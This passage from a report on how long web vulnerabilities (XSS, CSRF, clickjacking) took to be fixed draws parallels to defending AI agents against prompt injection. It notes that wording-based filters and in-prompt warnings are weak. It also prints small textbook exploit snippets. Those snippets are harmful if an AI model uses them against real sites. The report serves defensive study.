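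The filters also created new vulnerabilities. Early versions edited suspicious pages to make them safe, and attackers used those edits to introduce XSS into sites that had none. Browsers then let sites have the filter block the whole page instead, but this leaked information. An attacker could load someone else's page in a frame, put a guess about its contents in the request, and see whether the filter blocked the page. By repeating this, the attacker could gradually read text that the same-origin policy was supposed to protect.

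Eduardo Vela Nava, a senior security engineer at Google, said the company had reviewed three months of internal XSS bugs that triggered its own filter, the XSS Auditor, and had found a way around the filter for every one. Security Boulevard's *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities* (2019) quotes him as saying that the filter also made it harder to persuade developers to fix their bugs, because the browser reported that it had stopped the attack.

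Microsoft removed the cross-site scripting filter from its Edge browser in October 2018. In July 2019, Sepez (2019) proposed removing Chrome's filter, the XSS Auditor, in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, giving "Bypasses abound" as his first reason. Google disabled the Auditor three weeks later, according to Chromium's *XSS Auditor*. Apple kept its filter until 2021, when Fulgham (2021) called the benefit "small (perhaps nonexistent)" in *Intent to Remove*. Firefox had never included a filter.

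Browser filters were the fastest way to reach users, but they achieved very little over 13 years. This supports David C's doubts about filtering out prompt injections by their wording, although AI companies can correct their filters faster than browser makers could. The browser filters are gone, but Helme found 163,114 sites still sending the header that used to control them, more than in 2022.

### Content Security Policy

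A Content Security Policy (CSP) is meant to protect visitors even when a site's encoding fails. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, led the work from 2009, according to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*. The site sends the browser a list of rules along with each page. A simple policy looks like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'
```

This policy tells the browser to run only scripts that come as separate files from the site's own origin. It blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, like the attacker's script in the search example. But most websites in 2009 were full of legitimate inline scripts. Their owners could either move all that code into files or add the keyword `unsafe-inline`, which allows every inline script, including an attacker's.

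Most sites chose the easier option and wrote weak policies. Google researchers collected policies from about 1.7 million hosts in the company's search index. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) reports that attackers could get around 94.72% of the 26,011 distinct policies, and that 99.34% of the hosts with a CSP gained no protection against XSS from it. The share of hosts is presumably higher than the share of policies because many hosts used the same weak policies.

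Even careful developers often failed, because they listed whole domains as trusted sources of scripts. Of the 15 domains that policies listed most often, 14 hosted something an attacker could exploit. Some addresses, for example, return data inside a call to a function whose name the requester chooses. An attacker can supply code in place of the name, and the browser runs it because it comes from a trusted domain. A trusted domain might also host AngularJS, a popular library that looks for templates in a page and executes them, which lets an attacker inject a template instead of a script.

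Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody could keep such a list safe for a complex application. They recommended using a nonce instead, a new random value that the server creates for each page and puts in both the policy and the site's own script tags. The browser runs only scripts that carry the right value, which an attacker can't guess. They also proposed a keyword, `strict-dynamic`, that lets a trusted script load further scripts without a nonce for each. They had used this approach successfully in a popular, complex application.

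Nonces make CSP effective, but the site's software has to insert them in every legitimate script tag. Developers also have to rewrite some kinds of inline code, such as instructions attached to a button. Mozilla says CSP never spread widely enough to protect the many smaller sites, because it requires major changes to existing sites and continuous review by security experts.

### Encoding by default

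Another approach is to make encoding automatic, so that developers can't forget it. With a template library, the developer writes a page with marked slots for outside text, and the library encodes whatever goes into each slot according to whether the slot is in ordinary text, an attribute or a link. A developer who wants to insert raw HTML has to explicitly request an exception in the code, which reviewers can easily find. web.dev's *Prevent DOM-based cross-site scripting vulnerabilities with Trusted Types* recommends such templates for pages built on the server, with a nonce-based CSP as a second layer.

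These templates don't prevent DOM XSS, where the mistake is in a script already running in the page. The script might take text from the page's address and pass it to `innerHTML`, a browser feature that turns text into live HTML. The server may never receive the attacker's text, in which case it can't encode that text. DOM XSS became more important as sites moved more of their code into the browser.

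Google tried to prevent XSS through its programming tools. In the 2021 conference paper *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern argue that decades of inspecting and testing code haven't reliably removed XSS from complex applications. In their system, unsafe code doesn't compile, so the developer gets an error message before the program can run.

Trusted Types brings a similar check into the browser. When a site turns it on through its CSP, `innerHTML` and other dangerous features accept only values that have passed through a function the developer wrote to make text safe. Google says its security reviewers can then check that single function instead of searching a whole application for more than 60 kinds of risky operation. Based on bugs that outside researchers had reported, Google estimated that Trusted Types could prevent at least 61% of the DOM XSS its code-scanning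 tools missed.

The results inside Google were better than that estimate. The company had introduced Trusted Types in more than 130 services since 2019 and had observed no DOM XSS in any of them, according to Security Boulevard's *Google fights DOM XSS with Trusted Types* (2021). This is probably the best evidence that safe defaults can nearly eliminate a type of XSS within a few years. But the count is Google's own and covers only DOM XSS bugs that somebody noticed. Unlike a small online store, Google also controls its programming tools, employs many security engineers and makes a browser.

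Chrome began supporting Trusted Types in May 2020, but Safari didn't follow until September 2025 and Firefox until February 2026. web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026) lists the feature as newly available in all major browser engines, almost six years after Chrome introduced it. Wang (2025), in *Intent to ship*, explains that the standard had changed a lot since Chrome's first version, so Chrome needed an update too.

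Firefox 148, the same February release, was the first browser to ship the standard Sanitizer API. The API gives developers a function, `setHTML`, to use in place of `innerHTML`. In Mozilla's example, `setHTML` keeps a heading but removes an image with a script attached. Developers can adjust which elements it allows. At the time, Mozilla expected other browsers to follow soon.

The function does roughly what MySpace tried to do in 2005, which was to let harmless HTML through and remove the rest, but it runs in the browser rather than on the site's servers. Browser makers took more than 20 years to offer a standard tool for this. Site owners will find it much easier to adopt than CSP because they can often replace one function call with another, but they still have to find and change those calls.

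### What the surveys count

Two large surveys found a CSP on just over a fifth of sites. Helme found one on 170,057 of the 819,002 sites that responded, or 20.8%, compared with 1,365 sites in August 2015. The *Security* chapter of the 2025 Web Almanac, a regular study of the state of the web, found one on 21.9%, up from 18.5% the year before.

The surveys report very different rates of `unsafe-inline`, mainly because they divide by different totals. Helme found it in 46.8% of all policies, while the Almanac found it in 92% of policies that set keywords for scripts. A great many policies set none. On mobile pages, five short policies that only require encrypted connections or restrict framing (a defense against clickjacking) make up 54% of all the policies the Almanac found. Such policies have no reason to contain `unsafe-inline`, but they don't stop XSS either, so Helme's lower figure doesn't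 mean that the other half of the policies prevent it.

The different totals don't fully explain the gap between the two crawls. Nonces appear in 24.7% of all policies in Helme's crawl but in only about 20% of the script rules in the Almanac, where the smaller total should have produced a higher share. The two crawls must have included somewhat different policies. Helme visits the homepages of popular sites, while the Almanac covers tens of millions of pages and is from the previous year. Browsers also ignore `unsafe-inline` when a policy contains a nonce, so neither crawl's `unsafe-inline` percentage is exactly the share of useless policies.

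Nonces are a better rough measure of protection. Helme found them on 41,936 sites, about 5% of those that responded. Only 318 sites, or one in 2,600, required Trusted Types. Both counts may be too low, because Helme checks only homepages. He runs a company that helps sites monitor their policies, and says many of its customers use policies only on sensitive pages, such as payment pages.

A single policy requiring Trusted Types accounts for 12% of all policies on mobile pages in the Web Almanac, but this is probably weak evidence of what site owners have chosen. The Almanac gives no direct explanation for the figure. However, the policy sends its error reports to an address that mentions an Android check-in service, so it probably comes from one company's system.

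Site owners get some protections without choosing them. GoDaddy's website builder sends a CSP on 96% of its customers' sites, and the blogging service LiveJournal sends one on nearly all of its blogs. When such a platform changes its default, thousands of sites change at once, much as all of an AI company's customers get a new model together. But a default policy helps against XSS only if it restricts scripts, which is also the part most likely to break a customer's site.

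### Dating the milestones

| Milestone | Date for XSS | Time since first report |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Mid-December 1999 for reflected XSS; earlier for stored XSS | None |
| Public naming | February 2, 2000 | 7 weeks |
| Fix described | February 2, 2000 | 7 weeks |
| Platform support | About 2016 for CSP with nonces; February 2026 for Trusted Types | About 17 years; 26 years |
| Wide protection | No evidence of it by late 2026 | More than 26 years, if so |

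Platform support is hard to date because output encoding never needed help from browsers, so developers could apply it the day the advisory came out. The 2016 date for nonces comes from Weichselbaum and colleagues, who reported that the major browsers supported them by then, although some popular browsers still had only partial support for CSP. Trusted Types is the best candidate for a complete defense against DOM XSS, but the 2000 advisory described a different form of the attack.

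It is even harder to judge how widely sites are protected, because a crawler can read a site's CSP but can't check whether the server encodes its output correctly everywhere. Many sites with no CSP may be well protected by their templates. Nobody seems to have measured how many, so the 5% of sites with nonces is a poor guide to the share that are safe.

Vulnerabilities recorded in published software give some indirect evidence of how far the fix has spread. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, ranks XSS first in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), as it did in 2024. It compiled the list from the weaknesses behind 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). MITRE had not announced a newer list by the end of October 2026. In its 2009 birthday post, Microsoft had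 hoped to be celebrating the death of XSS within ten years.

First place doesn't mean that XSS does the most damage. Only seven of the XSS vulnerabilities behind the ranking were also in the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, compared with 20 for operating-system command injection, which ranked ninth. One possible reason is that defenses such as HttpOnly and CSP now make many XSS bugs less useful to attackers. Another is that the catalog mostly records break-ins to organizations' systems, while XSS usually harms individual visitors. The ranking also can't show whether an average website is safer than it was in 2000, because it compares types of bug with each other and there is far more software now.

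The US cybersecurity agency CISA blames the survival of old weaknesses like these on failures of organizational culture and secure design, and considers the technical problems solved (Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). It wants software makers to eliminate whole types of bug, as Google tried to do, so that customers don't have to keep patching them one at a time. CISA's explanation fits the e-commerce sites that read the 2000 advisory and did nothing. It fits DOM XSS less well, because until 2026 no site could have the browser enforce safe handling of text for all its visitors.

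## Cross-site request forgery: from hand-built tokens to a browser signal

The industry did better against cross-site request forgery (CSRF) than against XSS. A working fix was public by May 2000, more than a year before the attack got its present name, and by 2017 testers were finding the flaw in fewer than 5% of applications. Most of that progress came from web frameworks. Browser makers took until 2023 to give sites a reliable signal that a request came from another site. Mozilla and Apple also tried a more ambitious measure, but withdrew it because it broke logins.

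### A form that moves money

Suppose a bank's website has a form for sending money. An attacker puts a copy of the form on another site, fills it in and hides the fields:

```html
<form action="https://bank.example/send-money" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="to" value="attacker">
  <input type="hidden" name="amount" value="1000">
</form>
<script>document.forms[0].submit()</script>
```

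When a customer of the bank opens the attacker's page, the last line submits the form. The browser sends the request to the bank along with the customer's login cookie, and the bank transfers the money. The same-origin policy keeps the attacker from reading the bank's reply, but the attacker doesn't need it.

This form uses POST, the method browsers use to submit data. Browsers fetch pages and images with another method, GET. If the bank also accepts transfers by GET, the attacker doesn't need the form or the script. An image tag that points to the transfer's URL is enough, and it works in a forum post or an email.

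The browser attaches the cookie even though another site started the request. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains open-source software for the Go programming language, explains in *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2025) that this is mainly a legacy of how the web used to work. Changing it breaks things, especially single sign-on, where a user logs in to one site through an account at another.

### A fix before a name

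In 2000, the developers of Zope, a system for building websites and managing them through a browser, called the attack the "client side trojan". In the example on their *ClientSideTrojan* page, an administrator logs in to a web server's control panel and later follows an email link to a page that redirects the browser to the address that deletes the server. The developers confirmed that such attacks worked on a Netscape server and some webmail services. They probably wrote the page between the February 2000 advisory on XSS, which it cites, and May 9, when a Bugtraq post cited it.

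That post, *"ClientSideTrojan" bug* (Sitaker, 2000), already called the flaw a confused-deputy problem. Sitaker had answers for some versions of the attack but none for an innocent-looking form that the user submits by hand. The Zope developers wrote that there "probably isn't a 'solution'". But on May 11, Matthew Francis (2000) proposed one in a reply on Bugtraq. A site should put the user's session ID into every form that changes something and check it against the logged-in session before acting, so that an attacker who doesn't know the ID can't forge the form.

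The attack got its lasting name 13 months later. On June 13, 2001, John Percival warned Bugtraq that people could attack message boards by posting images. Peter W (2001), in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*, replied on June 15 that the problem was much wider, and named the whole class of attack CSRF, pronounced "sea surf". Filtering image tags wouldn't work, he explained, because a harmless-looking image address can redirect to a harmful one. Requiring POST would only make the attack a little harder. He insisted that the site under attack had to make the fix, by checking that the user had used its own form. For this he proposed a token, a random value that the site puts in the form and accepts only once and for a limited time.

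None of the training courses Peter W had taken on expensive, widely used web frameworks taught developers how to avoid the problem. He expected CSRF to be "a mess to deal with", and hardly anyone tried to fix it for several years. In September 2001 a post on Zope's developer list, *Vulnerability* (2001), explained that the flaw remained "because it's not well understood". Bleutgen (2002), in *What about the request method and the client side trojan?*, found nothing new on Zope's page since the previous October. When someone reported the attack to Bugtraq as new in December 2004, Tim Jackson (2004) pointed him to Peter W's analysis.

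So the Zope developers' pessimism was out of date within months at most. Specialists who now doubt that prompt injection has a complete fix could be making the same mistake, but their doubt rests on more than four years of failed attempts. And the CSRF fix needed no new invention, because it relied on the same-origin policy, which already stopped attackers from reading the secret in the bank's form.

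### Secret tokens

With a token, the bank's form has one more hidden field:

```html
<input type="hidden" name="csrftoken" value="8f2b61c09e7d">
```

The server generates the value at random, records which session it belongs to, and rejects any transfer that arrives without it. The attacker's page can still make the browser send a request, but it can't read the value from the bank's page.

Tokens are easy to get wrong, as Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) showed in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*. If the session ID itself serves as the token, as Francis suggested, a user who emails a saved copy of the page gives away the login. A separate random value avoids this, but the server then needs a large table matching values to sessions. Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework, avoided the table with cryptography. It computed the token *t* from the session ID *s* and a secret key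 *k*:

*t* = HMAC(*k*, *s*)

Anyone with the key can compute an HMAC, but reversing it is infeasible, so someone who learns *t* still can't work out *s*. The server recomputes *t* for each request and compares it with the value in the form.

Tools that added tokens automatically had faults too. One such tool, NoForge, put the token into every link on a page, including links to other sites, so those sites received the secret. Developers also tended to leave login forms unprotected, because a visitor who hasn't logged in has no session to tie a token to. Barth and his co-authors described an attack on such forms, which they called login CSRF. The attacker's page logs the victim in to a site under the attacker's account. The victim's searches on a search engine then appear in the attacker's history, and a credit card the victim adds at PayPal is added to the attacker's account.

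A token also offers no protection on a site with an XSS flaw, because a script running on the site can read it. One of Willison's posts tagged "csrf" describes a Twitter worm from April 2009 that took each victim's token and used it to copy itself into the victim's profile. Sites therefore had to fix XSS before they could fully rely on CSRF tokens.

Valsorda says the main drawback of tokens is that developers have to add them to all their forms and other POST requests. In September 2008, the researcher Bill Zeller, whom Willison quotes, warned site owners that if they hadn't specifically protected against CSRF, "chances are you're vulnerable".

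### Asking the browser where a request came from

A site doesn't need a secret if it can find out which page started a request. Browsers have long sent that page's address in a header called Referer (a misspelling of "referrer"). Peter W called checking it the "90% solution". But some requests arrive without the header. Rejecting them blocks honest users, and accepting them leaves the site open to attack, because an attacker can make the browser omit the header.

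Barth and colleagues measured how many users a strict check would shut out. In April 2008 they spent $200 on advertisements, which appeared 283,945 times and made each browser send test requests to their servers. The check would have shut out roughly 3 to 11% of users over unencrypted connections, but only 0.05 to 0.22% over encrypted ones. The difference suggested that network equipment, rather than the browser, was removing the header, probably for privacy, since a full address can reveal what someone searched for.

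They proposed a new header, Origin, which gives only the origin of the page that started the request, not its full address. Browsers would send it only with POST requests, so following an ordinary link would reveal nothing. If the browser couldn't determine the origin, it would send `null`, which a site could safely reject. Jonas Sicking (2008) had made much the same proposal on a standards mailing list that July, and Barth (2009), in *The HTTP Origin Header*, wrote it up as a draft internet standard.

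The researchers needed only eight lines of code to add the header to WebKit, the open-source core of Safari, and three to check it on a web server. But according to Valsorda, some browsers from before 2020 didn't send the header with POST requests. Sites therefore had to wait about 12 years after the working prototype before they could expect the header from every current browser.

### Defaults in web frameworks

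Sites adopted defenses before browsers provided one. Most developers build on a framework, a library that handles common jobs such as logins and forms, and a framework can insert and check tokens automatically. Rails had its HMAC tokens by 2008, and Django, a framework for the Python language, improved its protection in version 1.2 in May 2010. But that same month, Willison advised against OpenCart, a program for running online shops, because its maintainer refused to fix a CSRF flaw, denying responsibility for a client "stupid enough to click links in emails".

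OWASP added CSRF to its Top 10 list of web application risks in 2007. It was in eighth place when OWASP dropped it ten years later (*Top 10-2017 Release Notes*, 2017). In the announcement that November, OWASP (2017) said that the data no longer justified giving CSRF one of the eight places based on data, and that CSRF hadn't ranked in a survey of the security community either. According to OWASP, about 100% of applications had the flaw in 2007 and less than 5% had it in 2017, and developers who used a modern framework were "pretty much covered without doing anything".

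The evidence for the 5% is better than for the 100%. OWASP admits that it had no data on CSRF in 2007, so the 100% is an expert's impression, though Zeller's warning a year later supports it. The 2017 analysis covered more than 114,000 applications, but the data came from consultancies and security vendors, and applications that someone has paid to test may be better maintained than most. In *New OWASP Top 10 List Includes Three New Web Vulns*, Jeremiah Grossman told Dark Reading that CSRF was still common in older applications, which lack the frameworks' protection, and that its removal from the list partly reflected bias in the data. The true figure for all websites was probably above 5%, but it's hard to say by how much.

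Even so, the frameworks deserve most of the credit for the decline up to 2017, because the main browser changes came later. Chrome didn't start withholding cookies from forged form submissions by default until 2020, and the signal Valsorda recommends wasn't available everywhere until 2023. Willison's comment on the news of the decline was "Defaults really do matter." OWASP also saw the decline as a success for its own list, which may be partly right, since a place in the Top 10 gave framework developers a reason to act. But the list alone couldn't protect a site whose developers had never read it.

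In the same announcement, OWASP could not yet foresee XSS going the same way. Frameworks had begun to resist XSS too, but their task was harder. A framework can stop CSRF with one check as each request arrives, but to stop XSS it has to handle outside text correctly wherever a page uses it, and developers often have good reasons to insert raw HTML. Prompt injection looks more like XSS in this respect, because an agent needs to read outside text to work.

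### The SameSite default

Roy Fielding, one of the main designers of the web's protocols, disagreed with Peter W about who should fix CSRF. He argued in 2009 that if browsers send stored logins to other sites without the user's involvement, "the obvious fix is within the browser". Browser makers eventually tried this with an attribute called SameSite, which a site can add to a cookie:

```
Set-Cookie: session=31d4d96e; SameSite=Lax
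```

With `Strict`, the browser never sends the cookie with a request that another site started. With `Lax`, the browser still sends it when the user follows an ordinary link to the site, so people stay logged in when they arrive from an email, but it doesn't send it with the forged bank form. With `None`, the browser sends the cookie as browsers always had. Chrome and Firefox supported the attribute by 2018. At first it helped only sites that set it, but frameworks can set it for them. Rails 6.1 sets `Lax` by default, according to makandra, a German software company.

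Google wanted to protect the remaining sites by treating every cookie without the attribute as `Lax`. Sites that needed the old behavior would have to ask for `None`. The security writer Troy Hunt, quoted by Willison, predicted in January 2020 that this would "very likely break a bunch of stuff". Chromium's *SameSite Updates* page records what followed:

| Date | Step in Chrome |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Experiment with half the users of two test versions |
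| February 2020 | Gradual rollout to ordinary users begins |
| April 3, 2020 | Rollback because of COVID-19 |
| July 14, 2020 | Rollout resumes |
| August 11, 2020 | Target raised to 100% of users on current versions |

Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) explained the pause as a way to keep essential websites stable early in the pandemic. Google's Mike West acknowledged on a standards mailing list that the change was also breaking sites. In a message quoted by Veditz (2020), he wrote that the change had reached about 50% of ordinary users and that Chrome had rolled it back because of "unexpected breakage at a particularly bad time".

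Chrome's version had a large exception from the start. In some single sign-on systems, a site sets a cookie to record that a login has begun and sends the user to a second site to enter a password. The second site returns the user with a POST request. Under `Lax`, the browser would withhold the cookie from that request and the login would fail. For two minutes after a site sets a cookie with no SameSite attribute, Chrome therefore includes it in such requests. Firefox copied the exception to avoid breaking a Microsoft login, according to its developers' *Implement sameSite lax-by-default 2 minutes tolerance for unsafe methods*.

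Those two minutes are enough for some attacks. For example, if a site renews its cookie whenever the user loads a page, the exception applies for as long as the user is active. Chromium described the exception as temporary in 2019, but the IETF's *Cookies* (2025), the new internet standard for cookies, still permitted a similar one and also called it temporary.

Mozilla tested the new default for more than a year in Nightly, its most experimental version of Firefox. In November 2021 Niklas Gögge (2021) announced that it would ship in Firefox 96. Colleagues asked about unresolved reports of broken sites, but after further checks he went ahead. When the default reached ordinary users in January 2022, problems appeared at once on the sites of banks and universities. The smaller group of beta testers hadn't run into most of these problems, and Mozilla had to switch the default off immediately.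 Some of the broken sites worked in Chrome under the same default, and the developers couldn't at first explain why.

Mozilla later turned the default off even in Nightly. According to *Disable sameSite=lax by default on Nightly*, the default caused too many problems even with the two-minute exception. Frederik Braun, a security engineer at Mozilla, said that Mozilla couldn't ship the default without the exception, and that many of the attacks remained possible with it. Mozilla preferred to work on another protection, which keeps separate cookies for each site a user visits. Its developers closed the project, *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, without a fix and had no plans to try again in 2025. Firefox 149 still lacked the default in 2026, according to a Mozilla Support thread.

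Apple's attempt to make `SameSite=Lax` the default was shorter. *Update remaining tests to conform to new SameSite=Lax by default cookie behavior* (Wolfe, 2024) confirmed that the change in test versions of iOS 18 was intentional. But iPhone apps that set their own cookies could choose only `Lax` or `Strict`, so they had relied on the old default to get `None`. *iOS 18 does not allow a client application to specify SameSite=None* (Chon, 2024) reported on September 4 that the change broke the login in an organization's internal app. Apple released iOS 18 with the change anyway, and other companies complained that it caused their customers serious trouble. By October 3, iOS 18.0.1 had restored the old default.

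Valsorda concludes that the rollout of the default "has mostly failed due to widespread breakage". His verdict is fair as advice to developers, who can't rely on the default because visitors with Firefox or Safari don't get it and Chrome users don't always get it either. But it is too harsh as a description of what happened to users. By Chromium's account, the rollout resumed, went to all users and has stayed in place, so the default gives some protection to people who use old, unmaintained sites in Chrome, the most widely used browser.

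### A label on every request

Browsers also began sending a header called Sec-Fetch-Site, which describes how the page that started a request is related to the site receiving it. The value is `same-origin`, `same-site`, `cross-site` or `none`, which means the user started the request directly, for example from a bookmark. Web pages can't alter the header, and all major browsers have sent it since 2023. It didn't break old sites, because it only adds information and each site decides whether to use it.

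SameSite cookies don't stop forged requests from a different origin on the same site. For example, a company's old marketing blog at `marketing.example.com` and its application at `app.example.com` are `same-site` but not `same-origin`, so an attacker who finds an XSS flaw in the blog can use it to send forged requests to the application.

Valsorda recommends that a server, or preferably its framework, handle each request as follows:

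1. Allow GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which aren't supposed to change anything.
2. Allow the request if its Origin header exactly matches an entry on the site's list of trusted origins.
3. If there is a Sec-Fetch-Site header, allow `same-origin` and `none` and reject everything else.
4. If there is neither a Sec-Fetch-Site nor an Origin header, allow the request. It doesn't come from a browser made since 2020, so he assumes it can't be CSRF.
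5. Otherwise, compare the host and port in the Origin header with the Host header, which gives the address the request was sent to. Allow the request if they match and reject it if they don't.

The forged bank form fails at step 3, because the browser labels it `cross-site`. Step 5 is for old browsers and unencrypted sites. It can miss an attack from an unencrypted page on the same host, since the Host header doesn't include the scheme. The procedure also can't protect a site that moves money in response to a GET request, because step 1 allows all GET requests.

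Go 1.25, released in August 2025, includes this procedure in its standard library. Go's source code (2025) checks the trusted list only when it is about to reject a request, which gives the same results. Developers still have to switch the protection on, but they no longer have to edit their forms. In October 2025 Willison cited a figure of 94.18% for the share of users worldwide whose browsers send the header. In April 2026, with Claude Code doing much of the work, he replaced the tokens in Datasette, his program for publishing data, with the same kind of check.

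The IETF's new cookie standard, approved on December 2, 2025, still strongly encourages developers to use CSRF tokens alongside SameSite cookies.

The header works because ordinary software reads it and applies a fixed rule. Likewise, a label showing where an agent's text came from would be most useful if software used it to decide which of the agent's actions to allow.

### Dating the milestones

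| Milestone | Date for CSRF | Time since May 9, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | By May 9, 2000, in Sitaker's post and on Zope's page | None |
| Public naming | June 15, 2001 | 13 months |
| Fix described | May 11, 2000 | 2 days |
| Platform support | About 2020 for the Origin header; 2023 for Sec-Fetch-Site | About 20 years; 23 years |
| Wide protection | About 2017, by OWASP's figure | About 17 years |

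Developers had a fix for CSRF before the attack had its name, and most tested applications were safe from it before browsers offered much help. Forecasters who assumed that wide protection required browser support would have been wrong.

The 17 years also include a long period in which little happened. If the count starts when major frameworks had good protection, between 2008 and 2010, protection took seven to nine years to become widespread. Developers probably needed about that long to replace or upgrade their older applications. Companies may rebuild agents faster than they rebuilt websites, but they first need a defense good enough to make the default.

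The 2017 date depends on what counts as wide protection. That date fits applications that companies were actively developing and testing. Chrome's default has given the older applications that worried Grossman some protection since August 2020, without any work by their owners. Firefox and Safari still lack that default.

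## Clickjacking: a quick browser fix and slow uptake

Browser makers responded to clickjacking faster than to XSS or CSRF. The attack got its name in September 2008. Nineteen weeks later, Microsoft put a defense into a test release of Internet Explorer, and every major browser offered that defense within two years. But Mozilla had received a report of the problem in 2002. Website owners also have to switch the defense on themselves, and by June 2026 about 40% of popular sites had done so on their homepages.

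### Buying a laptop by accident

Suppose a shop lets logged-in customers buy something with one click. An attacker makes a page with a simple game and loads the shop's page on top of it:

```html
<button>Play</button>
<iframe src="https://shop.example/laptop"
  style="position:absolute; top:0; left:0; opacity:0"></iframe>
```

The frame is transparent, and the attacker positions it so that the shop's "Buy" button lies over the "Play" button. A visitor who clicks "Play" while logged in to the shop buys a laptop. The attack also works with a visible frame. In an example from Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part VII* (2009), the attacker covers the shop's picture of the laptop with a picture of a cat and leaves the order button showing.

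The usual CSRF defenses don't stop this. The frame contains the shop's own page, so the form has a valid token. The order also comes from the shop's origin, so the browser labels the request `same-origin`. Lekies, Heiderich and colleagues (2012) point out in *On the fragility and limitations of current Browser-provided Clickjacking protection schemes* that the shop may have no technical flaw, and that its server can hardly distinguish an intended click from a stolen one.

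### Reported in 2002, named in 2008

In June 2002, Jesse Ruderman complained to Mozilla in *iframe content background defaults to transparent* that its browser let one site display another site's page in a frame and add items to it. Robert O'Callahan, the developer who handled the report, saw no new danger. He replied that attackers could already place things over a frame or build a copy of the other site. Ruderman answered that a click in a real Amazon frame used the victim's login and could spend money, unlike a click on a copy.

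Ruderman suggested that a partly covered frame should turn gray and ignore clicks. O'Callahan objected that this would break the many sites with menus that opened over advertisements in frames. Another developer asked for an example exploit, and Ruderman could offer only hypothetical ones. His main example was also weak, because Amazon's donation box was an image, not a frame. Mozilla closed the report without a fix. Ruderman had warned that a later fix would be harder because sites would come to depend on the behavior.

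Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman rediscovered the attack around early 2007. In an October 2008 CGISecurity interview, *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack*, Grossman said they had later learned that browser makers had known about it since 2002. *Six-day antedating of "clickjacking"* (Hugo, 2016) traces the first use of the word to September 12, 2008, in the title of a talk the two planned for a security conference in New York.

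They withdrew the talk three days later because they learned from Adobe that one of their demonstrations relied on an unpatched flaw in an Adobe product, and Adobe wanted time to fix it. eWeek reported that Microsoft and other vendors had also asked them to hold back. Grossman told Dark Reading he was surprised that Adobe took responsibility for something he blamed on browsers (*Disclosure of Major New Web 'Clickjacking' Threat Gets Deferred*, 2008). Another researcher soon published a demonstration that took control of a visitor's webcam and microphone, and Adobe released a workaround the same day, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe releases Flash Player workaround to defend against clickjacking attack*.

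Websites changed between 2002 and 2008, while browsers worked in much the same way. In 2002 O'Callahan could think of one plausible victim, an eBay bidder whose view of an item someone had covered up. By 2008 a single click could delete a person's mail or add a friend on a social network. CSRF tokens had also begun to spread, which gave attackers a reason to look for a way around them. Price (2009), a Microsoft security manager, observes in *Birth of a Security Feature* that attackers don't need clickjacking against a site without CSRF protection.

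The webcam demonstration probably affected the timing most, because it was the working exploit that Mozilla's developers had asked for in 2002. Prompt injection had working examples from the start, so its history has no equivalent of clickjacking's six idle years, and 2008 is a better starting date for comparison than 2002.

In 2009 some experts thought the alarm was excessive. The Pwnie Awards, a tongue-in-cheek prize for security work, nominated clickjacking for Most Over-Hyped Bug that year. Hansen himself said he had never seen a real attack. By early 2012 Facebook was suing a company it suspected of clickjacking its users, and it estimated that the company earned $1.2 million a month.

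### Why scripts couldn't stop framing

Before browsers offered any help, some sites used a technique called frame busting. The page includes a short script like this one:

```js
if (top != self) {
  top.location = self.location;
}
```

If the page is inside a frame, the script replaces the whole window with the page itself, and the attacker's game disappears.

In *Busting Frame Busting* (2010), Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon searched the 500 most popular websites for frame-busting scripts. They found the scripts on 14% of the sites, including six of the top ten, and could get around every one.

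In one simple trick, an attacker's page could respond to PayPal's script with a box asking "Do you want to exit PayPal?", and a user who pressed "Cancel" stayed on the attacker's page. Another used the browser's XSS filter. The attacker put the beginning of the site's script into the frame's address, and the filter flagged the script as an injection and disabled it. Some scripts failed when the attacker placed one frame inside another, because of a browser security rule that members of the same research team had proposed.

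Sites that allowed exceptions often made mistakes in them. U.S. Bank let any site frame its pages if the site's domain contained "usbank", so `husbanken.no`, the domain of a Norwegian state bank, could frame them too. Only one of the sites that protected their main pages also protected its mobile version, although the same login often worked on both.

These scripts were weak because they ran inside a page whose surroundings the attacker controlled. A warning in a prompt has a similar weakness. Price adds that developers didn't originally write frame-busting scripts to prevent clickjacking, and that a measure rarely stops an attack it wasn't designed to stop.

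Rydstedt and colleagues proposed a better script, which hides the page until it has checked that the page is not in a frame. If an attacker disables the script, the page stays blank. They warned that unknown attacks might still defeat it, and recommended it only until browsers offered something better. Adobe had meanwhile protected its Flash settings page with frame busting. Ullrich explains in *New Flash Click Jacking Exploit* that a researcher got around this in 2011 by framing only the settings applet, without the page that contained the script.

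### A header from Microsoft

On September 25, 2008, Michal Zalewski of Google sent *Dealing with UI redress vulnerabilities inherent to the current web* to the mailing list of the WHATWG, a group that develops the HTML standard. The message listed five possible browser fixes. The simplest was a header that would let a site refuse to appear in another site's frames, which he jokingly named `X-I-Do-Not-Want-To-Be-Framed-Across-Domains`. Its main drawback was that every site would stay vulnerable until its owner added the header.

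Zalewski preferred a defense that was on by default. If anything from the outer page covered part of another site's frame, the browser would ignore clicks in that frame until up to a second after the obstruction was gone. This was close to Ruderman's idea from 2002. In a later message, Zalewski cited the history of XSS and CSRF as evidence that site owners wouldn't protect every page. He argued that if a default broke a harmless page, the owner could easily opt out, but if owners had to opt in, one forgotten page on a site like Facebook could cause widespread misery.

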